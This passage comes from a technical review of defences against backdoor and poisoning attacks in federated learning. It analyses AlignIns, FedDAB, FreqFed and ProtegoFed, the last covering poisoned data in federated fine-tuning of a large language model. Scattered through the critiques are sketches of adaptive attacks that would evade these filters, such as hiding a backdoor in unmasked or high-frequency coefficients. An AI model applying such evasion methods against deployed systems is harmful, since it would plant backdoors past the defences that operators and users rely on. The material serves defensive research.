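*Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2020) uses the same vote in a scheme where clients send only signs, and points out that the vote gives the median sign at each coordinate. The size of a client's change therefore has no effect on the vote. Four malicious clients out of 20 can decide a principal sign only where the 16 honest clients split 9 to 7 or evenly.

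In the following example, the global model has the six parameters (0.5, −0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6, −0.1), and C is malicious.

| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| C (malicious) | 0.28 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.28 | −0.18 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| E | 0.33 | −0.24 | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
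| Principal sign | + | − | + | + | − | + |

With k = 3, the measurements are as follows.

| Client | Norm | Cosine with the global model | Agreement on all six signs | Agreement on the three largest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.70 | 6/6 | 3/3 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.70 | 5/6 | 3/3 |
| C (malicious) | 0.38 | 0.71 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.77 | 4/6 | 3/3 |
| E | 0.42 | 0.70 | 5/6 | 3/3 |

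C's norm and cosine are both within the honest range. Counting all six signs doesn't expose C either, because the honest client D also disagrees with the majority twice. D's disagreements are changes of only 0.01, however, and the mask removes them. C's disagreements are among its largest changes, so its masked agreement is only 1/3, which gives a score of −2.5. (Pairwise distances would also expose C here, as they often do with so few coordinates.)

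The server also rejects D, whose cosine of 0.77 is 2.4 standard deviations above the median, although the honest values are close together. A radius of 1 makes such rejections almost unavoidable. The mean squared distance of values from their median is at least their variance, so the squared scores average at least 1. With an odd number of clients, the median client scores 0, so another must score beyond ±1 unless all the values are equal. If the scores followed a normal distribution, each check would reject about 32% of clients, and two independent checks would together reject about 53%, even with no attacker. Malicious clients with extreme values increase the standard deviation, which protects some honest clients from rejection.

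Xu and colleagues don't report how many honest clients AlignIns rejects. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival defence, criticises AlignIns for being sensitive to differences between honest clients when data are non-IID.

### Results against backdoors

The main tests had 20 clients, four of them malicious, and every client took part in every round. The clients trained a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 for 150 rounds or a VGG9 on CIFAR-100 for 100 rounds. The non-IID tests used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Malicious clients added a plus-shaped trigger to 30% or 50% of their images and used one of three attacks:

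- Badnet, which trains on the poisoned images and does nothing else
- DBA, which splits the trigger into four pieces and gives each malicious client one of them
- Neurotoxin, which here confines the malicious update to the 75% of coordinates that mattered least in the previous round's aggregated update

The table gives main-task accuracy without an attack, then the attack success rate averaged over the three attacks and both poisoning levels, in per cent. These averages are calculated from the paper's individual results, because several of its printed averages for non-IID data don't match those results.

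| Defence | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | CIFAR-100, IID | CIFAR-100, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 89.5 / 61.7 | 85.1 / 60.2 | 64.3 / 97.5 | 63.3 / 98.9 |
| Geometric median | 87.7 / 75.5 | 79.8 / 54.1 | 53.9 / 33.0 | 34.2 / 19.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 87.0 / 56.6 | 70.9 / 37.8 | 51.3 / 34.2 | 45.1 / 66.8 |
| FoolsGold | 89.5 / 42.6 | 86.0 / 35.8 | 64.1 / 70.8 | 62.8 / 70.2 |
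| Multi-Metrics | 89.2 / 61.1 | 82.0 / 73.5 | 63.3 / 99.3 | 60.2 / 99.8 |
| RLR | 79.2 / 2.9 | 59.9 / 1.4 | 44.3 / 52.5 | 35.8 / 42.0 |
| Lockdown | 88.6 / 6.9 | 84.1 / 5.2 | 62.9 / 27.4 | 60.9 / 16.9 |
| AlignIns | 88.6 / 2.2 | 83.8 / 1.9 | 63.5 / 0.6 | 59.2 / 0.7 |
| Perfect filter | 89.5 / 2.1 | 85.1 / 1.8 | 64.3 / 0.6 | 63.3 / 0.6 |

RLR reverses the server's step on coordinates where the signs of the clients' updates disagree, and Lockdown restricts each client's training to a subset of the parameters. The perfect filter removes all malicious updates and no honest ones, so its attack success rate comes only from ordinary classification errors.

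AlignIns comes within 0.2 points of the perfect filter's attack success rate in every column. RLR also keeps the rate below 3% on CIFAR-10, but it loses 10 points of accuracy on IID data and 25 on non-IID data. AlignIns loses little accuracy on most datasets, but it loses about four points on non-IID CIFAR-100, possibly because it rejects honest clients.

AlignIns also kept the attack success rate low in several variations of the CIFAR-10 experiments. When the server sampled 20 of 100 clients per round, the rate was 0.9% on IID data and 1.9% on non-IID data, while the backdoor succeeded almost every time against FoolsGold and Lockdown. Against F3BA, an attack that optimises its trigger, AlignIns kept the rate between 2% and 5%, compared with about 94% for plain averaging.

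AlignIns also withstood an untargeted attack called ByzMean. With 20% of clients malicious, plain averaging ended below 20% accuracy, while AlignIns reached 85% or more. SignGuard, which groups clients by their overall proportions of positive, negative and zero signs, performed about equally well. Using every sign, not just those of the largest changes, can therefore be enough when an attack disrupts the whole update.

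### What the two checks contribute

Xu and colleagues removed parts of AlignIns and tested the rest against Badnet on CIFAR-10, with half of the malicious clients' data poisoned.

| Version | Attack success rate, IID | Attack success rate, non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Sign check only, top 30% | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Direction check only | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both checks, top 70% | 2.2% | 61.8% |
| Both checks, top 50% | 2.2% | 77.9% |
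| Both checks, top 30% | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both checks, top 30%, with clipping (full AlignIns) | 2.4% | 1.7% |

On IID data, either check is enough on its own. On non-IID data, the backdoor succeeded on 86.3% of triggered images under plain averaging, and the sign check alone did no better. With both checks, the success rate was still almost 50%, and adding clipping reduced it to 1.7%.

Clipping happens after filtering, so it can't improve the filter's decision in the same round. It may help over many rounds by limiting the damage from each malicious update that gets through, so that the backdoor never becomes established in the global model. The experiment doesn't test clipping alone or clipping with only the direction check, the two versions that would show how much the signs contribute to the full defence.

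The evidence for choosing 30% is also weak. The success rate rises from 61.8% to 77.9% as the mask shrinks from 70% to 50%, then falls to 47.0% at 30%. If removing noisy coordinates were the main influence, the rate should fall steadily as the mask shrinks. The comparison also leaves out masks smaller than 30% and other mask sizes combined with clipping.

The choice of radius matters a great deal on non-IID CIFAR-10. When both radii were 2 instead of the default 1, Badnet succeeded on 57.5% of triggered images, and PGD, an attack that limits how far the malicious model moves from the global one, succeeded on 81.3%. Stricter filtering on direction also made PGD more successful. With the direction radius reduced to 0.5 and the sign radius kept at 1, it succeeded on 63.6%, compared with 2.3% at the default. On CIFAR-100, every tested combination kept both attacks below 1%. As with FedCPA's k,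 an operator who doesn't know the attack would have trouble finding the right radius.

### Attackers who know about the sign check

Xu and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks. In one, each malicious client copies the signs of a randomly chosen honest update. In the other, it uses the principal sign on every coordinate. Neither had a success rate above 2.4% on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Copying the principal sign gives an agreement of 100%, and AlignIns rejects unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones.

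These attacks are weak tests of AlignIns against an informed attacker. A better attacker would aim for the median agreement instead of the maximum. Forcing signs onto a poisoned update may also destroy the backdoor, and the paper gives no success rate for these attacks without a defence.

Fenaux and colleagues outline one way to do this. The attacker trains the top-k coordinates on clean data, so that their signs resemble those from honest clients, and hides the backdoor in the other coordinates while keeping the update's direction and length normal. They expect the attack to work but have not run it.

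In the earlier million-coordinate example, if an honest update has a norm of 10, the 700,000 coordinates outside the mask have a combined norm of about 4.7. An attacker could replace their values with changes of about 0.0056 each without altering the update's length or the sign of any coordinate in the mask. Together, these changes would have three times the norm of the attack in the original example, though spread much more thinly. Experiments would be needed to show whether such small changes can implant a backdoor and still pass the direction check.

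### The theoretical guarantee

Xu and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between AlignIns' output and the average honest update is at most

κ = (1 + m / (n − 2m)) · ((2/ε + 1)(2ν + ζ) + 8c²).

Here n is the number of clients, m the number of malicious ones and c the clipping threshold. ν bounds the random variation in honest clients' gradients, and ζ bounds how much those gradients differ because of uneven data. The constant ε > 0 must satisfy m < n / (3 + ε), so fewer than a third of clients may be malicious. The server must also keep at least n − 2m updates, and the clients' learning rate must be at most 1/(2τ), where τ is the number of local training steps.

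We can learn little about backdoors from the bound. With four malicious clients out of 20, it limits the squared distance between the output and the honest average to a value that is at least 10.7c². But clipping alone keeps the output's length to at most c. If the honest average's length is also at most c, the squared distance between the two is at most 4c², whichever clients the filter selects.

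The proof relies on clipping and on the number of updates kept, not on signs, so any other rule that clipped the updates and kept enough of them would have the same guarantee. The paper describes the bound as comparable to Krum's, yet Multi-Krum failed in many of the tests above.

The assumptions don't fit the experiments well. With no attackers, n − 2m equals n, so the server would have to keep every client, which a radius of 1 practically rules out. The learning rate of 0.1 would allow only five local steps, but each client made two passes over about 2,500 images, which takes more than five steps unless each batch contains at least 1,000 images.

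A further result bounds how far the global model can drift from one trained only by honest clients. The bound contains the factor (2 + 3μ²) raised to the sum of the squared server learning rates, where μ measures how quickly the gradients can change. If the server's learning rate stayed at its initial value of 1 for all 150 rounds, this factor would exceed 10⁴⁵. The bound is more useful with a decaying learning rate, which keeps the sum finite.

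### Adding each client's history: FedDAB

AlignIns checks each round separately. A record of many rounds might make it easier to identify an attacker whose behaviour differs from that of honest clients over time. *FedRecover* (2022) describes an earlier detector that predicts each client's update from its past updates and flags clients that repeatedly depart from the prediction. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) introduces FedDAB, a defence that combines a sign check much like that of AlignIns with information from earlier rounds.

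FedDAB also adds a term to honest clients' training loss that pulls the network's internal representation of each image towards the global model's and away from that of the client's previous model. This should make honest updates more alike. The server then measures each update's average cosine similarity to the other updates and its masked sign agreement. The 30% mask, the radius of 1 and the clipping are the same as in AlignIns.

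For the sign agreement, the server combines each client's current signs with its stored signs from the last H rounds, where H is 3 by default:

pᵢᵗ = sgn(sgn(Δᵢᵗ) + pᵢᵗ⁻¹ + pᵢᵗ⁻² + pᵢᵗ⁻³).

It adds the last three principal signs to the current vote in the same way. With 20 clients voting, three extra votes matter only when the result is close. In a client's own record, however, three of the four votes come from the past.

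Under this formula, if a client's three stored signs at a coordinate are all positive, a negative change gives −1 + 3 = 2, so the result is still positive. The server stores that result, and the same thing happens in the next round. As published, the formula therefore fixes a client's sign permanently once three stored signs agree. An attacker could send honest updates at first and reverse its signs later without changing its record, although the similarity check might still detect it. Storing the signs that clients sent, rather than the results of the formula, would avoid the problem.

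To use a client's history, the server must also recognise that client from one round to the next, whereas AlignIns allows anonymous updates. With a ResNet9, the history records take up 1.17 GB for 20 clients and 5.90 GB for 100.

Zhang and colleagues compared FedDAB with AlignIns under Badnet, DBA, Neurotoxin and PGD, using 20 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the four attacks.

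| Dataset | AlignIns, 30–40% malicious | FedDAB, 30–40% malicious | AlignIns, 50% malicious | FedDAB, 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.4% | 3.0% | 7.7% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 26.2% | 0.4% |

While honest clients are in the majority, the two defences differ by one point at most. FedDAB's advantage is clear only when half the clients are malicious. The 26.2% for AlignIns in that setting comes almost entirely from Badnet, which succeeded completely on CIFAR-100, while the other three attacks stayed below 2%. These figures come from the round with the highest main-task accuracy, so they don't show whether a backdoor worked better in other rounds.

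FedDAB's performance depends little on history. On CIFAR-100 with 30% of clients malicious, adding three rounds of history lowered the average attack success rate from 1.13% to 0.83%. Another test varied the length of the history on all three datasets.

| Rounds of history | Attack success rate, Neurotoxin | Attack success rate, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67% | 2.94% |
| 2 | 6.78% | 2.59% |
| 3 | 2.70% | 2.33% |
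| 4 | 2.45% | 1.97% |
| 5 | 2.98% | 2.04% |

Under Neurotoxin, the default of three rounds of history did not improve the result, and two rounds made it worse, mainly because the success rate on Fashion-MNIST reached 15.8%. Under PGD, the improvement was at most one point. For comparison, FedDAB's success rate on CIFAR-10 varied by up to half a point when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. Main-task accuracy did rise by just over one point with three rounds.

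The mask had a larger effect. Restricting the sign check to the top half of coordinates lowered the average attack success rate on CIFAR-100 from 4.1% to 1.2% without the change to local training, and from 1.5% to 0.8% with it. These results are more consistent evidence for selecting coordinates than AlignIns' own comparison of masks, because they average over four attacks and two levels of data skew.

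## Comparing low-frequency components: FreqFed

The defences described so far select individual coordinates of a client's model or update. *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) instead converts all of a model's weights into wave-like components and compares clients on the components that vary most slowly. Fereidooni and colleagues presented it at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2024.

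### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), a standard tool in data compression, rewrites a list of N numbers as a sum of N fixed patterns. The coefficient X[k] gives the amount of pattern k in the list:

X[k] = a[k] · Σₙ x[n] · cos(π(2n + 1)k / 2N),

where n and k run from 0 to N − 1, a[0] = √(1/N), and a[k] = √(2/N) for every other k. Pattern 0 is constant. As k increases, the patterns change more rapidly from one entry to the next, and "frequency" refers to this rate of change. Four short lists show how it works.

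| List | X[0] | X[1] | X[2] | X[3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 1.85 | 0 | −0.77 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.85 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | −0.65 | 0.50 | −0.27 |

A constant list needs only one coefficient, while a list with a single non-zero entry needs all four. With these factors a[k], the transform is orthonormal, so it preserves lengths, distances and angles. For example, the squares of the four coefficients in the last row add up to 1, the squared length of (0, 0, 0, 1). The original list can always be recovered from its coefficients.

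For a matrix, we apply the transform to every row and then to every column. The resulting coefficients X[i, j] with a small i + j correspond to patterns that vary slowly in both directions.

The formula printed in *FreqFed* has different factors. For an M × N matrix, it multiplies by √(2/MN) for each index that is zero and by 1 otherwise. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, this would shrink the lowest-frequency coefficients to about 0.0014 times their size or less. This is probably a misprint, since the paper treats the low frequencies as the most important.

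### How FreqFed filters clients

A round of FreqFed works as follows.

1. Each client trains the model and returns its complete weights.
2. The server applies the two-dimensional DCT to each client's weights.
3. It keeps the coefficients X[i, j] for which i + j is at most half the side of the matrix. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, that is 125,751 of a million coefficients, or about one eighth.
4. It calculates the cosine distance between every two clients' kept coefficients.
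5. The HDBSCAN algorithm groups the clients by these distances.
6. The server averages the complete models of the largest group, with equal weights, and discards the others.

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions, where many clients lie close together. It first links clients within a large distance of one another, then gradually lowers this distance so that big groups break into smaller ones. It keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of distances and treats clients outside these groups as outliers. It counts the distance between two clients as at least the distance from each one to its own k-th nearest neighbour, so that two clients that happen to be close don't link sparse regions. The server has to set a minimum group size, but not the number of groups or a distance threshold.

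Fereidooni and colleagues write of transforming "model updates", but their algorithm transforms the clients' weights θᵢ. These all contain the same global model φ. When the updates are small compared with φ, the cosine distance between two clients' models is roughly

‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² / (2‖φ‖²),

ignoring any difference that points in the direction of φ. FreqFed calculates this on the kept coefficients only. So although it uses an angle, it measures something close to the squared distance between the low-frequency parts of two updates. An attacker who enlarges those parts therefore becomes easier to detect, which would not be true if the server compared the angles of the updates themselves.

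FLAME's first step also clusters by cosine distance with HDBSCAN, but it does so on whole models. FreqFed, which shares three of its five authors with FLAME, first transforms the models and selects their low frequencies. It leaves out FLAME's clipping and noise.

### What the selection can add

Fereidooni and colleagues focus on low frequencies because earlier research found that most of the energy in a network's weights (the sum of their squares) lies in low-frequency components. It also found that networks learn low frequencies first when they approximate a function. They argue that a backdoor forces the network to learn an artificial link between a trigger and a label, which adds a pattern to the weights and shifts energy between frequencies.

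The transform alone cannot improve the comparison. It preserves angles, so a server that kept every coefficient would get the same cosine distances as one that compared the raw weights. Any advantage must come from discarding seven eighths of the coefficients, which helps only if the discarded coefficients contain more of the honest variation than of the malicious change.

The earlier million-coordinate example shows when that is true. Suppose the coordinates form a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, and an honest update again has a norm of about 10, while its kept coefficients have a norm of about 3.5. The next table compares three malicious additions, each with a norm of about 1.6.

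| Malicious addition | Increase in the whole norm | Increase in the norm of the kept coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 on 1,000 scattered coordinates | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.0016 on every coordinate | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.0016 on every coordinate, with signs alternating like a chessboard | 1.2% | almost 0% |

Selecting the low-frequency components exposes the uniform change and hides the alternating one. It does not help against the scattered change, because the transform spreads each altered coordinate over all frequencies, as it did with (0, 0, 0, 1). FreqFed is therefore more sensitive to changes that are similar across neighbouring positions in the matrix, whereas a defence such as AlignIns can pick out a few strongly altered coordinates.

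Those positions are mostly arbitrary. If we swap two hidden neurons and all their connections, the network computes the same function, but its weights appear in a different order. The lists (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) contain the same numbers, yet the two lowest frequencies hold 85% of the squared length in the first and 15% in the second. The comparison between clients remains fair because they all receive the same global model and so share the same order, but that order determines what the server discards. The order is less arbitrary within convolutional filters, where neighbouring weights apply to neighbouring pixels. The published algorithm starts from one square matrix and includes no step for fitting a network's many layers into it.

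In the finding that networks learn low frequencies first, "frequency" means how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, which is different from the frequency of its weights. A function that varies slowly with its input can have weights in any order. Fereidooni and colleagues mix meanings of frequency when they discuss an attack on speaker verification. They expect a trigger hidden in low-frequency sound to show up in the low-frequency components of the weights, but they don't explain what would connect the pitch of a sound with the position of a weight in a matrix.

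The finding about energy concerns how the weights are arranged, but it only describes where they are large. Filtering depends on where malicious and honest clients differ.

Three comparisons would show whether frequency matters:

- clustering on all the coefficients, which is the same as using plain cosine distance
- keeping an equal number of coefficients at random, or the high-frequency ones
- shuffling the weights before the transform, in the same random order for every client

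If shuffling made no difference, the defence would not depend on frequency. In a large model, a random eighth of the coefficients would usually preserve the distances between clients quite well, so FreqFed could work about as well as a plain cosine filter for reasons unrelated to frequency. Such tests should also report the distances between honest and malicious clients, since several defences may all reduce the attack success rate to zero. Fereidooni and colleagues don't report any of these comparisons.

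### Results against backdoors

The experiments used nine datasets, including images, text, speech, network traffic and graphs, and models with 66,000 to 20 million parameters. The table shows results from some of the backdoor tests, in per cent. Malicious clients made up 30% of all clients on CIFAR-10, 25% on Reddit, where the model predicts the next word of a post, and 49% on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech.

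| Dataset and attack | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, FreqFed | Main-task accuracy, no attack | Main-task accuracy, FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel pattern | 100.0 | 0.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10, several backdoors at once | 97.6 | 0.0 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-10, DBA | 93.8 | 0.4 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-10, edge-case | 73.4 | 4.1 | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 3DFed | 94.6 | 10.4 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
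| Reddit, Neurotoxin | 100.0 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| TIMIT, poisoned speaker model | 100.0 | 0.0 | 96.1 | 94.9 |

The edge-case attack uses rare inputs as triggers, and 3DFed combines several evasion techniques, including decoy models. The remaining success rates are close to the rates without any attack, such as 9.9% in the 3DFed test.

FreqFed also reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 15 combinations of graph dataset and network, with 49% of clients malicious. In a test on traffic from household devices, 98.5% of a botnet's packets went undetected under plain averaging and none did under FreqFed. The defence can fail when at least half the clients are malicious, because the largest group may then be the malicious one.

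The Neurotoxin result is interesting because this attack changes only coordinates that honest clients rarely alter, and such scattered changes should be no easier to detect in the low frequencies than in the whole model. The poisoned models may have differed enough from honest ones that a plain distance measure would also have detected them, but the Neurotoxin test did not include other defences for comparison.

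Fereidooni and colleagues compared FreqFed with other defences under constrain-and-scale, the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that penalises the malicious model for looking unusual. A quarter of the clients were malicious. The table gives main-task accuracy followed by attack success rate, both as percentages.

| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 / 100 | 56.0 / 100 | 85.4 / 100 |
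| Krum | 21.3 / 100 | 23.9 / 100 | 91.0 / 100 |
| Median | 22.1 / 0 | 45.1 / 0 | 89.6 / 100 |
| FoolsGold | 22.5 / 0 | 77.6 / 0 | 95.7 / 0 |
| DeepSight | 22.6 / 0 | 83.9 / 0 | 96.5 / 0 |
| FLAME | 22.5 / 0 | 85.6 / 0 | 96.1 / 0 |
| FreqFed | 22.6 / 0 | 86.5 / 0 | 96.5 / 0 |

DeepSight inspects each client's model for signs that its training data contained unusually few labels. FoolsGold, DeepSight and FLAME stopped the backdoor as completely as FreqFed did, although the *FreqFed* paper describes its own method as the only one effective on all three datasets. These three defences differ from FreqFed only in main-task accuracy, and FLAME's was never more than 0.9 points lower. This is the closest available comparison between FreqFed and a plain cosine filter, and it gives little reason to think that selecting low frequencies helps against backdoors.

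### Results against untargeted attacks

FreqFed's advantage over other defences is much larger against untargeted attacks. In these tests, 49% of clients were malicious and either flipped labels or used projected gradient descent (PGD), which here maximises the model's error while keeping malicious models within a set distance of honest ones. The table shows main-task accuracy in per cent. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

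| Defence | Labels, CIFAR-10 | Labels, MNIST | Labels, EMNIST | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, MNIST | PGD, EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.3 | 98.6 | 81.4 | 77.3 | 98.6 | 81.4 |
| None | 35.8 | 50.8 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 44.5 | 4.9 |
| Krum | 45.4 | 58.4 | 34.5 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.4 |
| DeepSight | 63.7 | 64.5 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| FLAME | 65.4 | 64.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 54.1 |
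| FreqFed | 77.1 | 97.8 | 81.2 | 77.1 | 98.3 | 81.3 |

FreqFed keeps accuracy within one point of its level without an attack and beats the best of the nine rival defences by 8 to 33 points. It does equally well when malicious clients send random updates.

Testing with 49% malicious clients may explain part of this lead. FLAME requires a cluster of at least n/2 + 1 clients. With 49 malicious clients out of 100, that cluster must contain all 51 honest clients or include a malicious one. FreqFed takes the largest group, which can leave out some honest clients and still exclude all the malicious ones. Krum's condition, 2f + 2 < n, also fails in this setting. Tests with 20% or 30% malicious clients would have shown more clearly whether FreqFed's selection of coefficients gave it an advantage.

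Uneven data had surprisingly little effect on FreqFed. Even when each client's images all came from a single class, it kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 75% under the PGD attack. Hsu and colleagues found that plain averaging reached only 30.1% in their most skewed settings, without any attack. Fereidooni and colleagues may have avoided this drop by starting from a well-trained model, as they did in another test. The difference is hard to explain because they don't state how many clients or rounds they used in the experiments with uneven data.

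### Another comparison with FLAME

In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their defence, SafeFL, with FreqFed and FLAME. SafeFL checks clients' models on synthetic data. By default, 30% of clients were malicious. The table shows selected results in per cent. STL-10 contains photographs, and FEMNIST contains handwritten characters grouped by writer.

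| Dataset | Honest clients kept without an attack, FLAME | Honest clients kept without an attack, FreqFed | DBA success, FLAME | DBA success, FreqFed | Accuracy under an untargeted adaptive attack, FLAME | Accuracy under an untargeted adaptive attack, FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57 | 81 | 6 | 5 | 59 | 79 |
| MNIST | 57 | 84 | 4 | 15 | 75 | 93 |
| FEMNIST | 61 | 88 | 7 | 3 | 44 | 62 |
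| STL-10 | 65 | 82 | 17 | 4 | 32 | 47 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56 | 89 | 11 | 63 | 29 | 42 |

FreqFed again does better than FLAME against an untargeted attack, this time with a more moderate share of malicious clients. It also rejects fewer honest clients, although it still rejects between 11% and 19% of them without an attack. FLAME keeps slightly more than half, close to the smallest cluster its rule allows, so cluster size may explain this difference too.

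In Dou and colleagues' tests, FreqFed limited the success rate of the DBA backdoor attack to 5% or less on three datasets, but the attack succeeded on 63% of triggered images from Tiny-ImageNet. Fereidooni and colleagues had reported a DBA success rate of 0.4% on CIFAR-10. Dou and colleagues had an interest in showing the weaknesses of existing defences, but their results suggest that the near-zero success rates in *FreqFed* do not hold on every dataset.

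### Attackers who know about the filter

Fereidooni and colleagues also tested attackers who try to exploit the design of FreqFed. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| What the attacker does | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, FreqFed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises low-frequency differences from honest models it knows | 100% | 0% |
| Penalises low-frequency differences from a model it trained honestly itself | 100% | 0% |
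| Replaces low-frequency coefficients with honest ones during training | 0% | 0% |
| Sends the same model, or nearly the same one, from every malicious client | 61–100% | 0% |

The first two attacks use the constrain-and-scale loss, but the penalty measures the cosine distance between low-frequency components. The reported tests set α, the weight of the classification error, to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for the penalty. This α may be far too high, because cosine distances between whole models are tiny. In the five-client example they were 0.002 to 0.003, so the penalty would add less than 0.001 to the loss and barely influence training. An attacker would need a much smaller α to hide effectively.

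An appendix partly addresses this problem with an attack that adjusts the strength of its constraint automatically. Fereidooni and colleagues report that this attack had a 0% success rate at malicious shares from 10% to 49%, whether or not the attacker knew the defence. They don't give the success rate without a defence, so we can't tell whether the backdoor survived the constraint.

In the test that replaced low frequencies, the attacker tried to move the backdoor into the coefficients that the server discards. After every pass over the data, the attacker replaced the low-frequency values with honest ones, converted the result back into weights and continued training. The backdoor failed even under plain averaging, so the test provides almost no evidence about FreqFed's effectiveness. The paper also argues that converting back relies on approximations, which would disturb the low frequencies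 again. But the inverse transform is exact apart from small rounding errors, so continued training more likely caused any remaining difference.

A less disruptive attacker could remove the low-frequency part of every training step, so that the backdoor develops only in the other seven eighths of the coefficients, and then add the low-frequency part of an honestly trained update. *FreqFed* does not test this attack. Such a test is needed to find out whether the higher-frequency coefficients can carry a backdoor.

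We can work out the result of an untargeted attack from the algorithm. Suppose a server keeps only the first two coefficients of a four-parameter model, and an attacker adds (2.7, −6.5, 6.5, −2.7) to its honest weights. This vector is ten times pattern 3, so it doesn't change the kept coefficients. In a large model, a malicious client could likewise add very large values to the high frequencies, and HDBSCAN would have no way to distinguish it from an honest client. If HDBSCAN placed the client in the largest group, the server would average the client's complete model, including the unchecked high frequencies. FreqFed has no limit on length to prevent this, whereas FLAME's clipping would reduce the damage.

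An attacker can exploit the clustering by sending the same model from every malicious client. Identical models form a very dense group, which could become the largest if honest clients with uneven data split into several groups. The test used the most difficult data, with only one class per client, and up to 49% of clients were malicious. The attack worked well without a defence, which makes this test more informative than the one that replaced low frequencies. FreqFed stopped the attack completely, whether training started from a random model or a pre-trained one. Fereidooni and colleagues suggest that honest models stay together because they pursue the same objective.

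In tests, FreqFed also reduced the attack success rate to 0% when the triggers were hidden in certain frequency bands of an image. However, the attacker did nothing to control the frequencies of the weights, which the server examines.

### Later uses of the transform

Anusuya and Renuka (2026), in *An Approach Utilizing Frequency Analysis to Counteract Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, keep the five DCT coefficients with the largest absolute values rather than the low-frequency ones. They tested three standard outlier-detection and clustering methods on MNIST with 11 clients. All three found the attackers when two clients were malicious, but K-Means missed some when there were three. The malicious models were 60% to 64% accurate, compared with at least 97% for honest ones, so an ordinary accuracy check would also have caught them. The study did not include backdoors or adaptive attacks.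 If the server compares only the absolute values, as the published formula implies, flipping the sign of an entire update would leave its features unchanged.

In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the DCT to the gradients of individual training examples. They assume that every client is honest but has unknowingly collected poisoned data. The clients are organisations that jointly fine-tune a large language model on questions and answers. Each trains only LoRA modules, which are small matrices added to the model. ProtegoFed filters the data once, before training begins.

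1. Each client calculates a gradient for every example, using one LoRA matrix in the model's last layer, and applies the DCT.
2. It reduces the coefficients to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar examples close together, and clusters the examples.
3. It sends the average of its largest cluster, in the original coefficients, to the server.
4. The server clusters these averages and returns the average of the largest group.
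5. Each client adds this global average to its examples, clusters them again and trains only on the cluster that contains it.

In the main tests, 10% of the data held by each of the 25 clients was poisoned. Across four datasets and four types of trigger, ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 16 settings. FreqFed, tested as a baseline, left the rate above 93% in 13 of them. Every client's model contained the backdoor, so FreqFed had no clean majority to select. FreqFed was not designed for this situation, and Zhao and colleagues suggest running both defences together when some clients are also malicious.

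ProtegoFed's success is not evidence that frequency matters, because the defence keeps every coefficient and its published transform is orthonormal. The distances and angles between examples are therefore the same before and after the transform. A method such as UMAP that works from these distances should give essentially the same result on the untransformed gradients. Zhao and colleagues don't report a run without the transform.

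Their tests do show that the choice of parameters matters. On WebQA, a question-answering dataset, ProtegoFed found all the poisoned examples using one LoRA matrix in the last layer, 82% using the corresponding matrix in a middle layer and 28% using the one in the first layer. With the other LoRA matrix in the last layer, it found only 37%. Sharing information between clients also helped. When the poisoned data were spread most unevenly, the detection rate was nearly 100% with the global average and about 50% without it.

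Zhao and colleagues also tried an attack that linked one trigger to four different outputs to make poisoned examples harder to distinguish. ProtegoFed found only 62% of these examples, but the backdoor succeeded just 0.75% of the time even without a defence.

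## Correcting coordinates instead of rejecting clients

FedCPA, FDCR, AlignIns and FreqFed select coordinates or frequencies to decide which clients to trust. If the server rejects an honest client, it loses everything that client learned. The server can instead keep every client and change how it combines their values on particular coordinates. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean also keep every client, but they treat all coordinates alike. Robust Learning Rate (RLR) singles out the coordinates on which clients disagree, while SparseFed and Lockdown limit which coordinates can change at all.

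### Reversing contested steps: Robust Learning Rate

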